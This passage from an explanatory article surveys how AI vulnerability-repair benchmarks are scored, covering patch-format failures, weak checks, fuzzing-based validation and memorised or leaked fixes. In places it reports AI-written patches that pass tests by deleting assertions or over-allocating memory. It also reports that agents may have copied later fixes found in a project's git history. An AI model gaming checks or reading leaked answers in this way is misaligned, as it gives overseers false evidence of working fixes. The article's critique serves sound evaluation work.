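The paper also tests eight of the models in SWE-agent. With it, DeepSeek V3 abstained 6 times, down from 20, and repaired 6 flaws, up from 3. DeepSeek R1 no longer abstained, but its repairs fell from 4 to 1. Across the eight models, repairs rose only from 11 to 13. Three models improved, two got worse and three stayed the same, which contradicts the paper's statement that most models improved.

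The agent loop didn't solve the format problem either. Only 17 of the 184 agent runs produced a diff that applied cleanly, compared with 12 without the agent. The models apparently still wrote the diffs themselves, since nearly every non-empty diff would have applied if the harness had computed it.

### Format failures in 2026

The models in VulnRepairEval date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models mostly work as agents and seldom have to write a diff themselves, but some patches still fail because of formatting errors.

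*AgenticRepair*, a multi-agent system, repaired 220 of the 300 vulnerabilities in SEC-bench. Of its 80 failures, 53 were improperly formatted patches and 25 were patches that left the program vulnerable. The system applies, builds and tests candidate patches as it works, so many of the 53 formatting errors may have occurred when it exported the final patch. If all 53 patches contained sound fixes, counting them would raise the success rate from 73% to 91%.

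Models also make mistakes when they call editing tools. In *Better Models*, Willison (2026) relays a report by the developer Armin Ronacher that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields when calling the editing tool in Pi, an open-source coding agent. Older Claude models didn't do this. The edit was usually correct, but Pi rejected the call and the model had to try again. Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models on the tools in its own agent, Claude Code, and that this made them worse with other tools. A rejected call normally uses up only one turn, but under a tight limit like the 20 turns in Gatti Pinheiro's CVE-Bench, a few rejections could leave the model without enough turns to finish the repair.

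Unfamiliar formats also cause trouble for models that aren't working as agents. When Cheng and colleagues described a new diff format to larger models and gave one example, GPT-5 produced no valid edit in 7% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 58%. DeepSeek-V3.2 often wrote ordinary unified diffs instead, which didn't apply.

Capable models, though, produce wrong fixes much more often than malformed ones. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) found that 64–69% of failures by coding agents using five such models were incorrect edits to the right functions. In *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark of general software tasks, incorrect fixes were also the largest group of failures, ahead of missing, invalid and empty patches. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84% on PatchEval-Verified, so it failed at most 16% of cases for any reason, including format errors. The strongest models therefore probably lose few cases to format errors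 when the editing tools suit them.

### Recording each kind of failure

A single solve rate hides all of these differences. *AgenticRepair* sorts its failures into four groups, which would look like this for the caption library:

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| No patch | The model reports that the library is safe |
| Patch doesn't apply | The hunk header has `+41,7` instead of `+41,8` |
| Patch doesn't compile | The new check uses `length`, which doesn't exist |
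| Flaw remains | The new check allows captions of up to 100 bytes |

The first group includes several kinds of failure that should be counted separately. VulnRepairEval counts a claim that the code is safe together with a missing answer, although the claim is a wrong judgement and the missing answer may be a technical fault. Refusals on safety grounds and timeouts are also distinct kinds of failure. Timeouts caused most of DeepSeek-R1's failures in Claude Code.

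Some runs fail for reasons unrelated to the model's ability to repair code. *Pairing Matters* (2026) sorted 1,100 failed agent runs into five types, one of which covers breakdowns between the model and the software around it. These include sandbox crashes and finished patches that the harness lost or made invalid. A benchmark that counts such runs as failed repairs will underrate the model.

Benchmarks should record separately whether the model found the right code, because a diff can be both malformed and in the wrong place. *Pairing Matters* checks this by comparing the files a patch changes with those in the reference patch, so it would count a valid fix in another file as a miss.

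The harness also has to confirm that the patched program compiles before running the PoC. A program that was never built can't crash, so a harness that checks only for a crash could count a patch with a missing semicolon as a successful repair.

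## Deciding whether a patch fixes the flaw

No general method can decide whether two programs behave the same on every input. Every benchmark therefore relies on a check that accepts some bad patches, rejects some good ones, or both. The table shows both kinds of error for the caption library, with the checks in rough order of strength.

| Check | A bad patch that passes | A good patch that fails |
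|---|---|---|
| Exact match | None, unless the reference patch is faulty | `len > 64` in place of `len > sizeof(caption)` |
| CodeBLEU | The original function, unchanged | A check in the function that reads `len` |
| Language model as judge | A sensible check that uses an undefined name | A fix that looks unlike the maintainers' |
| Human rating | A check with a subtle gap | A fix that looks unlike the maintainers' |
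| Single PoC | A `read_caption` that returns at once | Hardly any |
| Regression tests | A patch that cuts long captions to 64 bytes | A fix that trips over a brittle test |
| Developer's tests | A patch that covers only the tested calls | A fix that returns an error code other than `-1` |
| Further crashing inputs | A `read_caption` that returns at once | Any fix, if fuzzing hits an unrelated bug |
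| Output comparison | A patch that cuts long captions to 64 bytes | A fix that changes harmless output |

The first four checks only read the patch, while the other five run the patched program.

### Comparing the patch with the maintainers' fix

Exact match accepts a patch only if it is identical to the reference patch, so it rejects many good ones. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study in which about 25% of the correct patches from repair tools did the same thing as the developers' patches but with different code. Language models write code more freely than the tools of that time, so the share is probably higher now.

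Similarity scores give partial credit instead. A popular one is CodeBLEU, which *CodeBLEU* (2020) defines as a weighted sum of four parts:

CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · BLEU_weight + γ · Match_ast + δ · Match_df

- **BLEU** comes from machine translation. It measures how many short runs of tokens (names, symbols and keywords) in the patch also occur in the reference.
- **BLEU_weight** does the same but gives more weight to keywords such as `if` and `return`.
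- **Match_ast** compares syntax trees, which represent the grammatical structure of code. It is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the patch.
- **Match_df** compares data flow. It is the share of links of the form "this variable's value comes from that one" in the reference that also occur in the patch. Variables get neutral names first, so renaming one makes no difference.

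*Out of the BLEU* (2022) gives weights of 0.4 to each of the last two parts, so structure counts for much more than wording.

Researchers often calculate the score over the whole function, which rewards unchanged code. Six of the eight lines in the fixed version of `read_caption` are already in the vulnerable version. In a 200-line function, a patch that changes nothing would score close to 1. Small mistakes that matter also barely lower the score. If a model writes `len < sizeof(caption)` instead of `len > sizeof(caption)`, only one character differs, but the library rejects short captions and still overflows on long ones.

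*Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair* (2026) tries to solve the first problem by comparing only the lines that the model and the developer added or removed. A patch that changes nothing scores 0, and one that makes the developer's exact edit scores 1. But this score still can't separate good fixes from bad ones. The correct check `len > 64` and the reversed check above each share only one added line, `return -1;`, with the reference. The paper recommends the score only for screening out empty patches and some that just delete code.

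*Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz* (2024) tested whether a high CodeBLEU score predicts that a patch will pass when the program runs. It used 111 patches that changed code in roughly the same place as the developer's fix, which should have favoured the metric, but CodeBLEU still did not reliably indicate patch quality.

A static analyser needs no reference patch, but its results can be hard to interpret. *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair* tried the scanner Semgrep, which reported no findings for 9,131 patches. The patches were for functions cut out of their projects, and only 372 compiled. Semgrep reports no findings for code it can't parse, and its default rules cover few of the weaknesses in the study. A clean report could therefore mean that the code was safe, that Semgrep couldn't parse it, or that the rules didn't cover its weakness.

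### Asking a language model or a person

A language model used as a judge can recognise that `len > 64` and `len > sizeof(caption)` are equivalent. For each vulnerability in PatchEval, Wei and colleagues gave two judges, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, the vulnerability's details, the reference patch and a model's patch, and asked for a verdict with reasons. On the runnable cases, the verdicts agreed with the test results 76% to 81% of the time. Wei and colleagues conclude that a judge is a practical substitute for tests when an approximate result is enough.

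That conclusion is too generous because most of the patches failed the tests, so a judge that rejected every patch would also have agreed with the tests about 77% to 81% of the time. The published counts imply that only about half of the patches the judges accepted had passed the tests, and that the judges rejected more than half of all the patches that passed. PatchEval's overly strict original tests may explain some of this disagreement, and newer models may judge better than these two.

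In one example from the paper, the judge is clearly wrong. It approved a patch for CVE-2019-19499 in Grafana, a tool for displaying data, because the patch replaced string formatting with a safer method of building the database connection string. But the patch also called functions from a package that the file didn't import, so the program didn't compile.

Human raters are not fully reliable either. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, reports that people who rated patches independently had an agreement score (Fleiss's kappa) of only 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When raters shared a rubric with the root cause, what a fix must do, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions, agreement between pairs rose to 0.53–0.84 on a similar scale.

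Even with rubrics, raters sometimes disagree about whether a patch fixes the flaw. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the raters were unanimous on only 81 of 115 patches before discussion. A language model using the rubrics disagreed with the final human consensus on 25 patches, often ones the raters had also found difficult.

Published human ratings are also hard to check. Yu and colleagues surveyed repair systems whose developers compared patches by hand, and found that none of the papers on general repair or on narrower tasks disclosed the examiners' criteria.

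### One PoC and the project's old tests

Running the PoC on the patched program avoids most of these problems. It rarely rejects a good patch, because any real fix must stop the known input from triggering the flaw. Some flaws, such as race conditions, don't show up on every run, so Le and colleagues run each PoC ten times and reject the patch if any run triggers the flaw.

But a patch can also stop the PoC by disabling a feature, and regression tests catch only some of the patches that do this. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, the ten models wrote 478 patches that passed the PoC, and 66 of them (14%) failed the functionality tests. *Vul4Py* found a similar share, one in eight. The true share in PatchEval may be higher because many of its cases have no functionality tests.

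However, old tests seldom cover the exact behaviour that a fix affects. In the three model runs by Le and colleagues, 95% to 97% of patches passed the regression tests, including many that failed stronger checks. *PatchBench* cites a study of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities. The study found that 16% to 38% of the patches from the competitor Team Atlanta and from Claude Code were semantically incorrect despite passing every automatic check.

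### Two patches for PHP's `range()`

Yu et al. and Le et al. both use a PHP bug to show what the old tests miss. PHP's `range()` function returns the values between two endpoints, so `range(1, 5)` gives five numbers and `range('a', 'e')` gives five letters. According to PHP's documentation, if one endpoint is a number and the other is a string such as `'0'`, the function should convert the string and return numbers.

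PHP gives each value a numeric type tag, which is 5 for a floating-point number, 6 for a string and 7 for an array. If either endpoint has a tag of 6 or more, `range()` enters its string-handling code, which has to send mixed pairs back to the numeric code. It identified those pairs by adding the two tags. A sum below 12 meant that at least one endpoint wasn't a string.

The rule fails for tags 5 and 7, which add up to exactly 12. The function then treats the pair as two strings, reads a floating-point number as if it were text, and crashes. The maintainers replaced the sum with a separate check of each tag:

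```diff
- if (start_type + end_type < 2*IS_STRING)
+ if (start_type < IS_STRING || end_type < IS_STRING)
```

A repair tool left the faulty condition in place and added two checks just before the unsafe read. The checks throw an error if either endpoint is not a string.

Both patches stop the crash, and both pass PHP's existing tests. The maintainers also added a test that calls `range(9.9, '0')` and expects ten numbers, from 9.9 down to about 0.9. Their own fix returns these numbers, while the tool's patch throws an error because the first endpoint isn't a string. (The test's title names this call as one that used to crash, so PHP apparently gives the one-digit string the tag 7. The simplified code in the two papers doesn't show this, and Le and colleagues give a call with an empty array as the PoC.)

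The new test correctly rejects the tool's patch here, because the patch breaks behaviour described in PHP's documentation. A careful programmer could have known about that behaviour without seeing the test.

### How often the maintainers' new tests change the verdict

Yu and colleagues measured how common such patches are. They collected 209 vulnerabilities from 20 C and C++ projects, including PHP, the main Python interpreter and the browser engine V8. Each case has a PoC, the project's old tests and the tests maintainers wrote for the fix. The researchers left out fixes that also changed the program's features, because a new test could then require a feature the model could not have known about.

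They ran three repair systems, each with two language models, five times on every vulnerability. That gave 6,270 attempts.

| System and model | Passed PoC and old tests | Also passed developer's tests | Share of passing patches then rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.5% | 50.1% | 40.1% |
| PatchAgent, GPT-4.1 | 76.4% | 44.5% | 41.7% |
| San2Patch, Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.3% | 20.7% | 49.8% |
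| San2Patch, GPT-4.1 | 37.9% | 19.6% | 48.2% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.0% | 19.6% | 32.3% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4.1 | 14.4% | 8.3% | 41.3% |
| All attempts | 47.1% | 27.1% | 42.3% |

Of the 2,952 patches that passed the PoC and the old tests, 1,250 failed the developer's new tests. The outcome depended heavily on the vulnerability. For 59 of the 209 vulnerabilities (28%), at least one patch passed the older checks but none of those patches passed the new tests, despite up to 30 attempts per vulnerability. For another 65 (31%), every patch that passed the older checks also passed the new tests. The systems often make the same mistake, so agreement between independent attempts is weak evidence that a patch is right.

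The researchers then read all 1,702 patches that had passed every test and compared them with the developers' fixes.

| Judgement | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the developer's fix | 1,266 | 74.4% |
| Correct, but a less clear or direct repair | 208 | 12.2% |
| Correct, but slower or uses more memory | 56 | 3.3% |
| Wrong, because it gets around a check | 172 | 10.1% |

The last group includes patches that delete an assertion (a statement that stops the program if something is wrong) and patches that allocate far more memory than the program needs so that an overflow does no visible damage. About one bad patch in ten thus passes the developers' tests.

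Tests can also reject good patches, and the study can't show how often. The researchers sorted the 1,250 rejected patches into 680 that violated a specification, 515 that misidentified the root cause and 55 that followed poor coding practice. They had no category for a sound patch rejected by a narrow test. They also counted a patch as misidentifying the root cause if it changed a different function from the one the developer changed, although some flaws can be fixed in more than one place.

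Some of the tests accept few alternative fixes. One for Exiv2, a library that reads image metadata, requires a particular exit code and an exact error message. One for HDF5, a data-storage library, requires a particular function to report failure. A patch that made this function return an empty result might be just as safe, but it would fail the test. Whether that is the model's mistake depends on whether the project documents the expected behaviour or follows a convention that the model could have found in the code.

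Of the 2,952 patches that passed the older checks, 1,530 (52%) were functionally correct, assuming every rejection was right. The true share is probably somewhat higher because some of the rejected patches may have been correct.

Developers' tests accept some incorrect patches and reject some correct ones, so the pass rate on them is not strictly an upper or lower bound on the share of correct patches. Yu and colleagues treat it as an upper bound, while Le and colleagues treat it as a lower bound.

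### Three generations of Claude

Le and colleagues used developers' tests to compare an older Claude model with two newer ones on their 112 bugs. All three models used the same agent and the same prompt, which included build and test instructions but no proof of concept (PoC).

| Model | PoC | Regression tests | Developer's tests | PoC-passing patches that fail developer's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
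| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

A third of the Claude Opus 4.7 patches that passed the PoC check failed the developer's tests. The model had nearly solved the dataset by the PoC check alone, so a benchmark that used only the PoC would have greatly understated how much work was left.

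From the oldest model to the newest, the pass rate on the developer's tests rose by 16.9 percentage points (19 more patches) and the PoC pass rate by 12.5 (14 more patches). This contradicts the paper's claim that results on the developer's tests improve much more slowly than PoC results. The newest model was therefore better both at stopping crashes and at matching what the maintainers wanted. Each model was run only once, so small differences, such as the one between the two Sonnet models, could be due to chance.

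The developer's tests catch nearly every bad patch that the PoC catches. Across 734 results in the paper's controlled experiments, only one patch passed the developer's tests but failed the PoC. But many fixes come without new tests. Le and colleagues excluded such bugs, so their dataset probably over-represents well-maintained projects, as *Vul4Py* does.

### Fuzzing the patch and comparing program state

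When the maintainers wrote no test, a benchmark can generate its own inputs. Meta does this in AutoPatchBench, its set of 136 C and C++ cases. A patch must first compile and stop the original crash. Meta then fuzzes the patched program for ten minutes with the same setup that found the flaw, and rejects the patch if a new crash appears.

The last step, differential testing, runs the patched program and the correctly fixed program on the same inputs and compares their internal state. The two fixes may be in different functions, so the software looks for the nearest function that leads to both, then compares arguments, return values and local variables in that function's caller. It runs each input three times and ignores values that change between runs.

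Meta tried this on 113 simpler cases, in which the root cause lies within a single function. Its patch generator, which ran on several language models, stopped the crash in about 60% of cases but produced a patch that passed all the checks in only 5% to 11%. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, it stopped the crash in 61.1% of cases and passed all the checks in 5.3%.

These final rates are very low partly because the generator was basic. It could rewrite only a function named in the crash stack, and its models date from early 2025 or before. The results are more useful as a test of the checks, because security experts reviewed some of the patches. Llama 4 Maverick produced 73 patches that stopped the crash, and 44 of them survived the fuzzing. Differential testing accepted 12 of the 44, but the experts considered only 5 of them correct.

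More than half of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. Differential testing removed 32 bad patches and no good ones. But the sample had only five good patches, so this result is compatible with differential testing wrongly rejecting as many as about 45% of good patches.

*PatchBench* criticises the comparison of internal state because a good patch could reach the same result through different intermediate values and still fail. The method can also be too lenient. In some cases, the original PoC never reached the point of comparison in the correctly fixed program, so there was nothing to compare. If both programs timed out, Meta counted their behaviour as the same.

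### How PatchBench checks a patch

*PatchBench* compares what the program finally produces instead of its internal state. The standard is the program with the audited reference patch applied, and the check works as follows:

1. A directed fuzzer starts from the PoC, follows the same path through the program for part of the way and then branches off. It runs for ten minutes and produces many close variants of the PoC.
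2. An ordinary fuzzer runs for another ten minutes to reach other parts of the program.
3. The researchers run every input on the vulnerable program and on the correctly patched one. Inputs that crash only the vulnerable program form the crashing set, and inputs that crash neither form the benign set.
4. A patch passes the security check if no input in the crashing set causes a sanitizer error.
5. It passes the semantic check if it causes no sanitizer error on the benign set, gives the same output as the correctly patched program on that set, and passes every unit test that the correctly patched program passes.

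The output may be a set of decoded values, a file or a function's return value, depending on the program. The researchers run the correctly patched program three times on each input and discard any input whose output varies.

The directed fuzzer found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability, compared with 4 for the ordinary fuzzer. AutoPatchBench uses only ordinary fuzzing, which is probably one reason so many wrong patches passed its fuzzing step.

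### Eleven agents on 213 tasks

The researchers tested 11 agents. Three are systems from the AI Cyber Challenge, including RoboDuck and Team Atlanta's Atlantis, and the other eight are general coding agents. The table shows a selection of the agents. A task counts as solved only if the patch passes both the security check and the semantic check.

| Agent | Original PoC | Security check | Semantic check | Solved |
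|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |
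| Mean of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

On average, the agents stopped the original PoC in 83.1% of tasks but solved 45.3%, so testing with the PoC alone inflates the success rate by a factor of 1.83. The extra crashing inputs account for a little less than half of the drop, and the semantic check accounts for the rest. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the PoC in 207 tasks but solved only 126.

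The factor of 1.83 probably doesn't apply to vulnerabilities in general, because *PatchBench* includes only flaws whose proper fix lies outside the functions in the crash stack. These are the cases in which adding a check at the point of the crash is most likely to stop the PoC without removing the cause.

The ranking also changes. OpenHands with GPT-5 is fourth by PoC pass rate, only one or two points behind the three leaders, but eighth by tasks solved, about 15 points or more behind them. It also solves fewer tasks than OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which stops far fewer PoCs, but that difference is only four tasks out of 213 and could more easily be due to chance. The larger gap between GPT-5 and the leaders is much harder to explain by chance, and a benchmark that used only the PoC would have missed it.

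In the semantic check, an average of 95.7% of patches ran on benign inputs without sanitizer errors, while 79.9% passed the unit tests and 75.5% passed the output comparison. Patches typically failed because the patched program printed something different, decoded a value wrongly or wrote a different file.

The unit tests in *PatchBench* rejected far more patches than the old regression tests did in the study by Le and colleagues. One possible reason is that *PatchBench* uses newer versions of the projects, whose test suites may already include the developer's tests that maintainers wrote when they first fixed the flaw.

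### Errors that remain in the strongest checks

Comparing outputs can reject a sound patch if the program has more than one correct output. *PatchBench* tested for this by removing the output comparison and keeping everything else the same, which raised the average share of solved tasks by 8.1 percentage points. For Codex, 18 more patches passed. The researchers read all 18 and found that none was a valid fix. Fifteen failed to correct the faulty behaviour at its source, and three rejected valid inputs.

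This is good evidence that the comparison rarely rejects sound patches, and it is stronger than Meta's result, which rests on five good patches. But it covers one agent, and the people who designed the check also did the review. They looked only at patches that failed the output comparison and passed every other check. A sound patch that also failed a unit test, for instance because the test and the comparison expected the same error message, would not have been among the 18.

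The researchers read the patches that had passed every check and found that 7.1% of those from Codex and 6.8% of those from Atlantis still left part of the root cause in place. Excluding these patches would remove nine of Codex's 126 solved tasks and lower its result from 59.2% to about 55%. The fuzzers had not produced an input that exposed the remaining faults, and twenty minutes of fuzzing can't cover every path through a large program.

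The output comparison also doesn't cover inputs that used to crash the program. On these, *PatchBench* requires only that the patched program cause no sanitizer error, so a patch can either reject the input or process it. This allows different designs and avoids the narrowness of some developers' tests. But a patch that cuts long captions to 64 bytes would pass, since every caption it handles wrongly used to overflow the array. The repair tool's patch for `range()` might pass for the same reason, unless one of the project's unit tests covered the call.

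Developers' tests often specify the right behaviour on inputs that used to crash, while output comparison covers many more inputs overall, so neither can replace the other.

Both also require an existing fix for the flaw. A maintainer with a new vulnerability has no correctly patched program to compare against and no test from a finished fix. *PatchBench* suggests comparing the patched program with the vulnerable one on benign inputs instead. This would catch a patch that disables a feature, but it would also flag a correct patch that is meant to change how the program handles benign inputs.

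## Memorised fixes, leaked answers and faults in the test setup

Even a perfect check of a patch can't show how the model produced it. The model may have worked out the fix, remembered it from training, or found it in a file or on a web page during the test. Benchmarks also sometimes understate a model's ability because a fault in the test software makes a sound patch count as a failure.

### How published fixes reach the training data

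Every CVE in these benchmarks has a public fix. Language models train on public text and code, which can include the fix commit, the advisory and any discussion of them. A model can also learn the fix without training on the commit, because training sets usually contain recent copies of popular repositories. Every copy of the caption library made after the fix, for example, contains the length check.

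*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) searched The Stack v2, a public collection of training code that ends in September 2023, for the fixes from six benchmarks of ordinary Python and Java bugs. It found 62% to 79% of them, depending on the benchmark. CVE fixes of the same age come from similar projects, so a similar share of them is probably in training data. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because of concerns about such exposure.

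A benchmark can also end up in a model's training data. Camporese and Massacci (2025), in *Repairing vulnerabilities without invisible hands*, give the example of PrimeVul, a set of vulnerable and fixed functions. PrimeVul was on GitHub 14 months before its paper appeared at a conference, so even a model older than the paper may have trained on it.

*VulKey* (2026) reports much less overlap. Its repair system uses StarCoder, an open model with a tool for searching its training data. The tool matched 13 of 435 PrimeVul test functions, and VulKey repaired two of those 13. But the tool searched for the vulnerable input code, so it can miss the exposure that matters most, which is to the repaired code in copies of the project made after the fix.

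Exposure to a task in training also doesn't always raise the score. Wu and colleagues used each model's outputs and each repository's history to estimate which tasks the model had probably seen, then removed those tasks from two leaderboards. On tasks of medium difficulty, the solve rates of the top ten entries fell by more than 20% in relative terms. The drop shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that newer models generalise better. Part of the drop may come from difficulty, because the remaining tasks were mostly ones whose fixes had disappeared from the code before the training cutoff, and code that developers rewrite so soon may be harder to repair.

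### Measuring how closely patches match

*PatchBench* looks for memorised patches with a similarity score called DiffBLEU. It has the same four parts as CodeBLEU but applies them to code changes:

DiffBLEU = 0.3 · BLEU + 0.3 · BLEU_weight + 0.2 · Match_ast + 0.2 · Match_df

The first two parts compare the changed lines of the model's patch with those of the developers' patch. They treat added and removed code separately, ignore comments, and replace literal values such as numbers and error messages with placeholders. The other two parts compare the structure and data flow of the surrounding code, but only where relevant to the change, so unchanged code inflates the score less.

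The researchers count a patch as memorised if it scores above 0.75. Changed lines that match perfectly contribute 0.6, so an average match above 0.375 in the surrounding code is enough to pass the threshold.

To choose the threshold, three security researchers read 100 patches by the model Kimi K2.6 and judged which were substantially similar to the developers' fixes. On a second set of 100, they agreed with every patch that DiffBLEU flagged and found that it had missed 1.1% of the rest. That is one patch in roughly 90, so DiffBLEU flagged at most 13 patches, too few to support a strong claim that it produces no false positives. The researchers were also judging only similarity and could not know whether the model had remembered a fix.

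The main study used the 300 tasks in SEC-bench and tested each model in two ways. In one, the model worked on its own with the code that the developers had changed but no access to the repository. In the other, it worked as an agent with the whole repository, the PoC and the ability to test its patch. The table gives the share of patches that scored above 0.75.

| Model | On its own | As an agent |
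|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% (OpenHands) |
| Average | 11% | 25% |

### Why a close match doesn't prove memory

In one SEC-bench task, from the image library OpenEXR, Codex added the same check as the developers, in the same place and with the same return value. Its comment and error message were different, and it also changed a loop limit. Codex could have memorised the fix, or the fix could just be the obvious one. Two programmers who had never seen the caption library's fix could easily both write `if (len > sizeof(caption)) return -1;`, because the array's size and the error convention are already in the code.

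In *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, Garg and Degiovanni (2025) report that all 14 models they tested wrote the developers' exact two-line fix for CVE-2013-5960, a flaw in an encryption library. The fix switches to an encryption mode that detects tampering and requires a 128-bit authentication tag. Both are standard choices, so general knowledge of cryptography could explain the match just as well as memorisation.

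The rise from 11% to 25% is also ambiguous. *PatchBench* suggests that agents gather more context, which helps the model recall the fix. But agents can also compile and test their patches, so they probably produce more correct ones, and correct patches for a simple flaw tend to look alike. Comparing only the patches that work would help separate these explanations.

Some agents may also have looked up the fix during the test. According to Le and colleagues, SEC-bench keeps each project's full git history, where an agent can find the later fix. The *PatchBench* paper doesn't mention removing this history for the memorisation study. If it was still there, some matches may be copies of a commit the agent had just read. The score would still be unreliable, but the remedy would be to remove the later history from the repository rather than to find newer vulnerabilities.

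The score can also miss remembered fixes. Wu and colleagues point out that a model may remember the logic of a fix but express it in different code, and that an agent may revise its patch many times before it finishes. The 25% figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on memorisation. *PatchBench* acknowledges that no patch can be traced to training data, which the model developers keep secret, but still calls the flagged patches "memorized".

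Le and colleagues argue that memory can't fully explain the scores on their 112 bugs. A model that reproduced the developers' fixes would also pass the developers' tests, yet many of the patches that stopped the PoC failed them. This is a good argument against exact recall as the main source of success, but it doesn't rule out vaguer memories, such as which function was at fault.

### Giving the model the wrong line

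Camporese and Massacci propose a test for memorised fixes that doesn't depend on comparing patches. They plan to give a model a vulnerable Java function with one line marked as the bug, and to move the mark 2, 4 or 8 lines up or down from the correct place. They expect a model that reasons from the marked line to fail when the mark is wrong, and a model that remembers the fix to ignore the mark. If most successes come from memory, a large error in the location should lower the success rate no more than a small one.

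To check this, the plan uses equivalence tests, which drug regulators use to check that a generic medicine works like the original. Finding no significant difference between large and small errors wouldn't be enough, since a small study can easily miss a real difference. The plan also includes rewritten versions of the vulnerable functions, and these versions have no published fix.

The paper is a study plan, and its only result is an illustration with GPT-3.5. It uses a nine-line function that, on line 6, wrongly treats every item in a list as a number. When the mark was on line 2, which contains only an opening bracket, GPT-3.5 still wrote the developers' fix. When the mark was on line 8, it described a different problem there and wrote a wrong patch. Camporese and Massacci ask how the first result could be likely without memorisation. One answer is that the function is short and has one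 obviously risky operation, so a careful reader would also ignore a mark on a bracket.

The results of the location hints that Wei and colleagues tried in PatchEval are ambiguous in the same way. Pointing models to the wrong lines reduced the number of successful repairs only slightly, which could mean that the models had memorised the fixes or that they read the whole function and ignored the hint. Pointing them to the correct lines did help, which would be surprising if they were mostly reciting fixes they already knew.

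### Real and artificial vulnerabilities

If models rely on memory, they should do worse on unpublished flaws. Garg and Degiovanni tested this with 15 real Java vulnerabilities from Vul4J and 41 artificial versions of them. An earlier project had made the artificial versions by using a small language model to change the fixed code until the original tests failed again in the same way. Each of the 14 models, most from 2023 and 2024, got only the vulnerable function and one attempt.

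At least one model fixed 8 of the 15 real vulnerabilities (53%) but only 10 of the 41 artificial ones (24%). Garg and Degiovanni conclude that the models struggle to generalise beyond patterns they have seen.

The totals exaggerate the difference between real and artificial cases. Three CVEs account for 23 of the 41 artificial cases, and no model fixed those three in their real form either. One of them, in the graphics library Batik, needs a newer version of a dependency, which a model can't supply by editing a single function. Without these three CVEs, the totals are 8 of 12 real cases and 10 of 18 artificial ones, and chance could easily explain that gap. Some models still did much worse on the artificial cases. GPT-4o, for example, fixed 5 of the 12 real cases and 2 of the 18 artificial ones.

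Such gaps may also have causes other than memory. A real vulnerability is often a missing check, while an artificial one may be a check that is subtly wrong. In the artificial version of CVE-2018-1000850, a path traversal flaw, the code still checks for dangerous paths but passes the wrong variable to the check. A model can easily mistake such code for a finished fix. The real and artificial versions also have the same correct answer, the developers' fixed function, so a model that remembered this function should have an advantage on both.

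### Using vulnerabilities disclosed after training

The most direct countermeasure is to test a model on flaws that became public after its training data ends. *JavaVulBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting vulnerable Java code, labels CVEs from before each model's cutoff as "risky" and later ones as "clean", and reports a separate score for the clean set.

*SIExBench* (2026) applies the idea to repair, using 161 flaws that expose sensitive information, for example by writing a password to a log file. Zhang, Wang and colleagues combined six repair systems with three models and split the tasks at 16 February 2026, the latest date that any model's training data could have reached. The average solve rate was 29.5% on the 105 older tasks and 31.6% on the 56 newer ones, so the models showed no visible advantage on tasks they could have seen in training.

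This is better evidence about memory than any similarity score, because it measures whether exposure raised the results. It also fits the small effect that Wu and colleagues found for models from 2025. But with only 56 newer tasks, the comparison could have missed an advantage of around ten percentage points. AI projects also supply 42 of the 63 tasks from 2026 but none of those from before 2023, and if the newer tasks are easier, that could hide an effect of memory. The comparison doesn't apply directly to SEC-bench, whose C and C++ bugs are older and have had more time to spread through training data.

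A set of new vulnerabilities also goes out of date quickly. Zhang and colleagues tested four newer models, including GPT-6 Luna, but reported their results separately because the models were released after the dividing date and could have been trained on the tasks that were meant to be new. A benchmark that relies on dates therefore needs a steady supply of new CVEs, each with a working build and a PoC.

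### Moving old flaws into newer code

Another approach is to change old vulnerabilities so that the published fixes no longer fit. Security experts can also write new vulnerabilities, as they did for the AI Cyber Challenge, but this is expensive, and that competition had only 63. *PatchBench* instead reuses old vulnerabilities from ARVO and automates much of the work.

The researchers reverse the developers' fix to get a code change that puts the flaw back. They search the project's later history for the newest version that accepts this change. The program must still compile, the PoC must cause the same sanitizer error, and the developers' fix must still prevent it. If the surrounding code has changed slightly, the software retries the change with fewer lines of context.

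At this point, a model could still reproduce the old fix. The researchers therefore rewrite the code around the flaw without changing what it does. Their tools rename variables, restructure loops, swap blocks and operands, and insert distracting code. Another tool makes a larger change, such as moving a condition into a new function, and a person repairs anything that breaks. For the caption library, the result might look like this:

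```c
int read_caption(const char *src, size_t n)
{
    char buf[64];
    copy_text(buf, src, n);
    return store_caption(buf, n);
}
```

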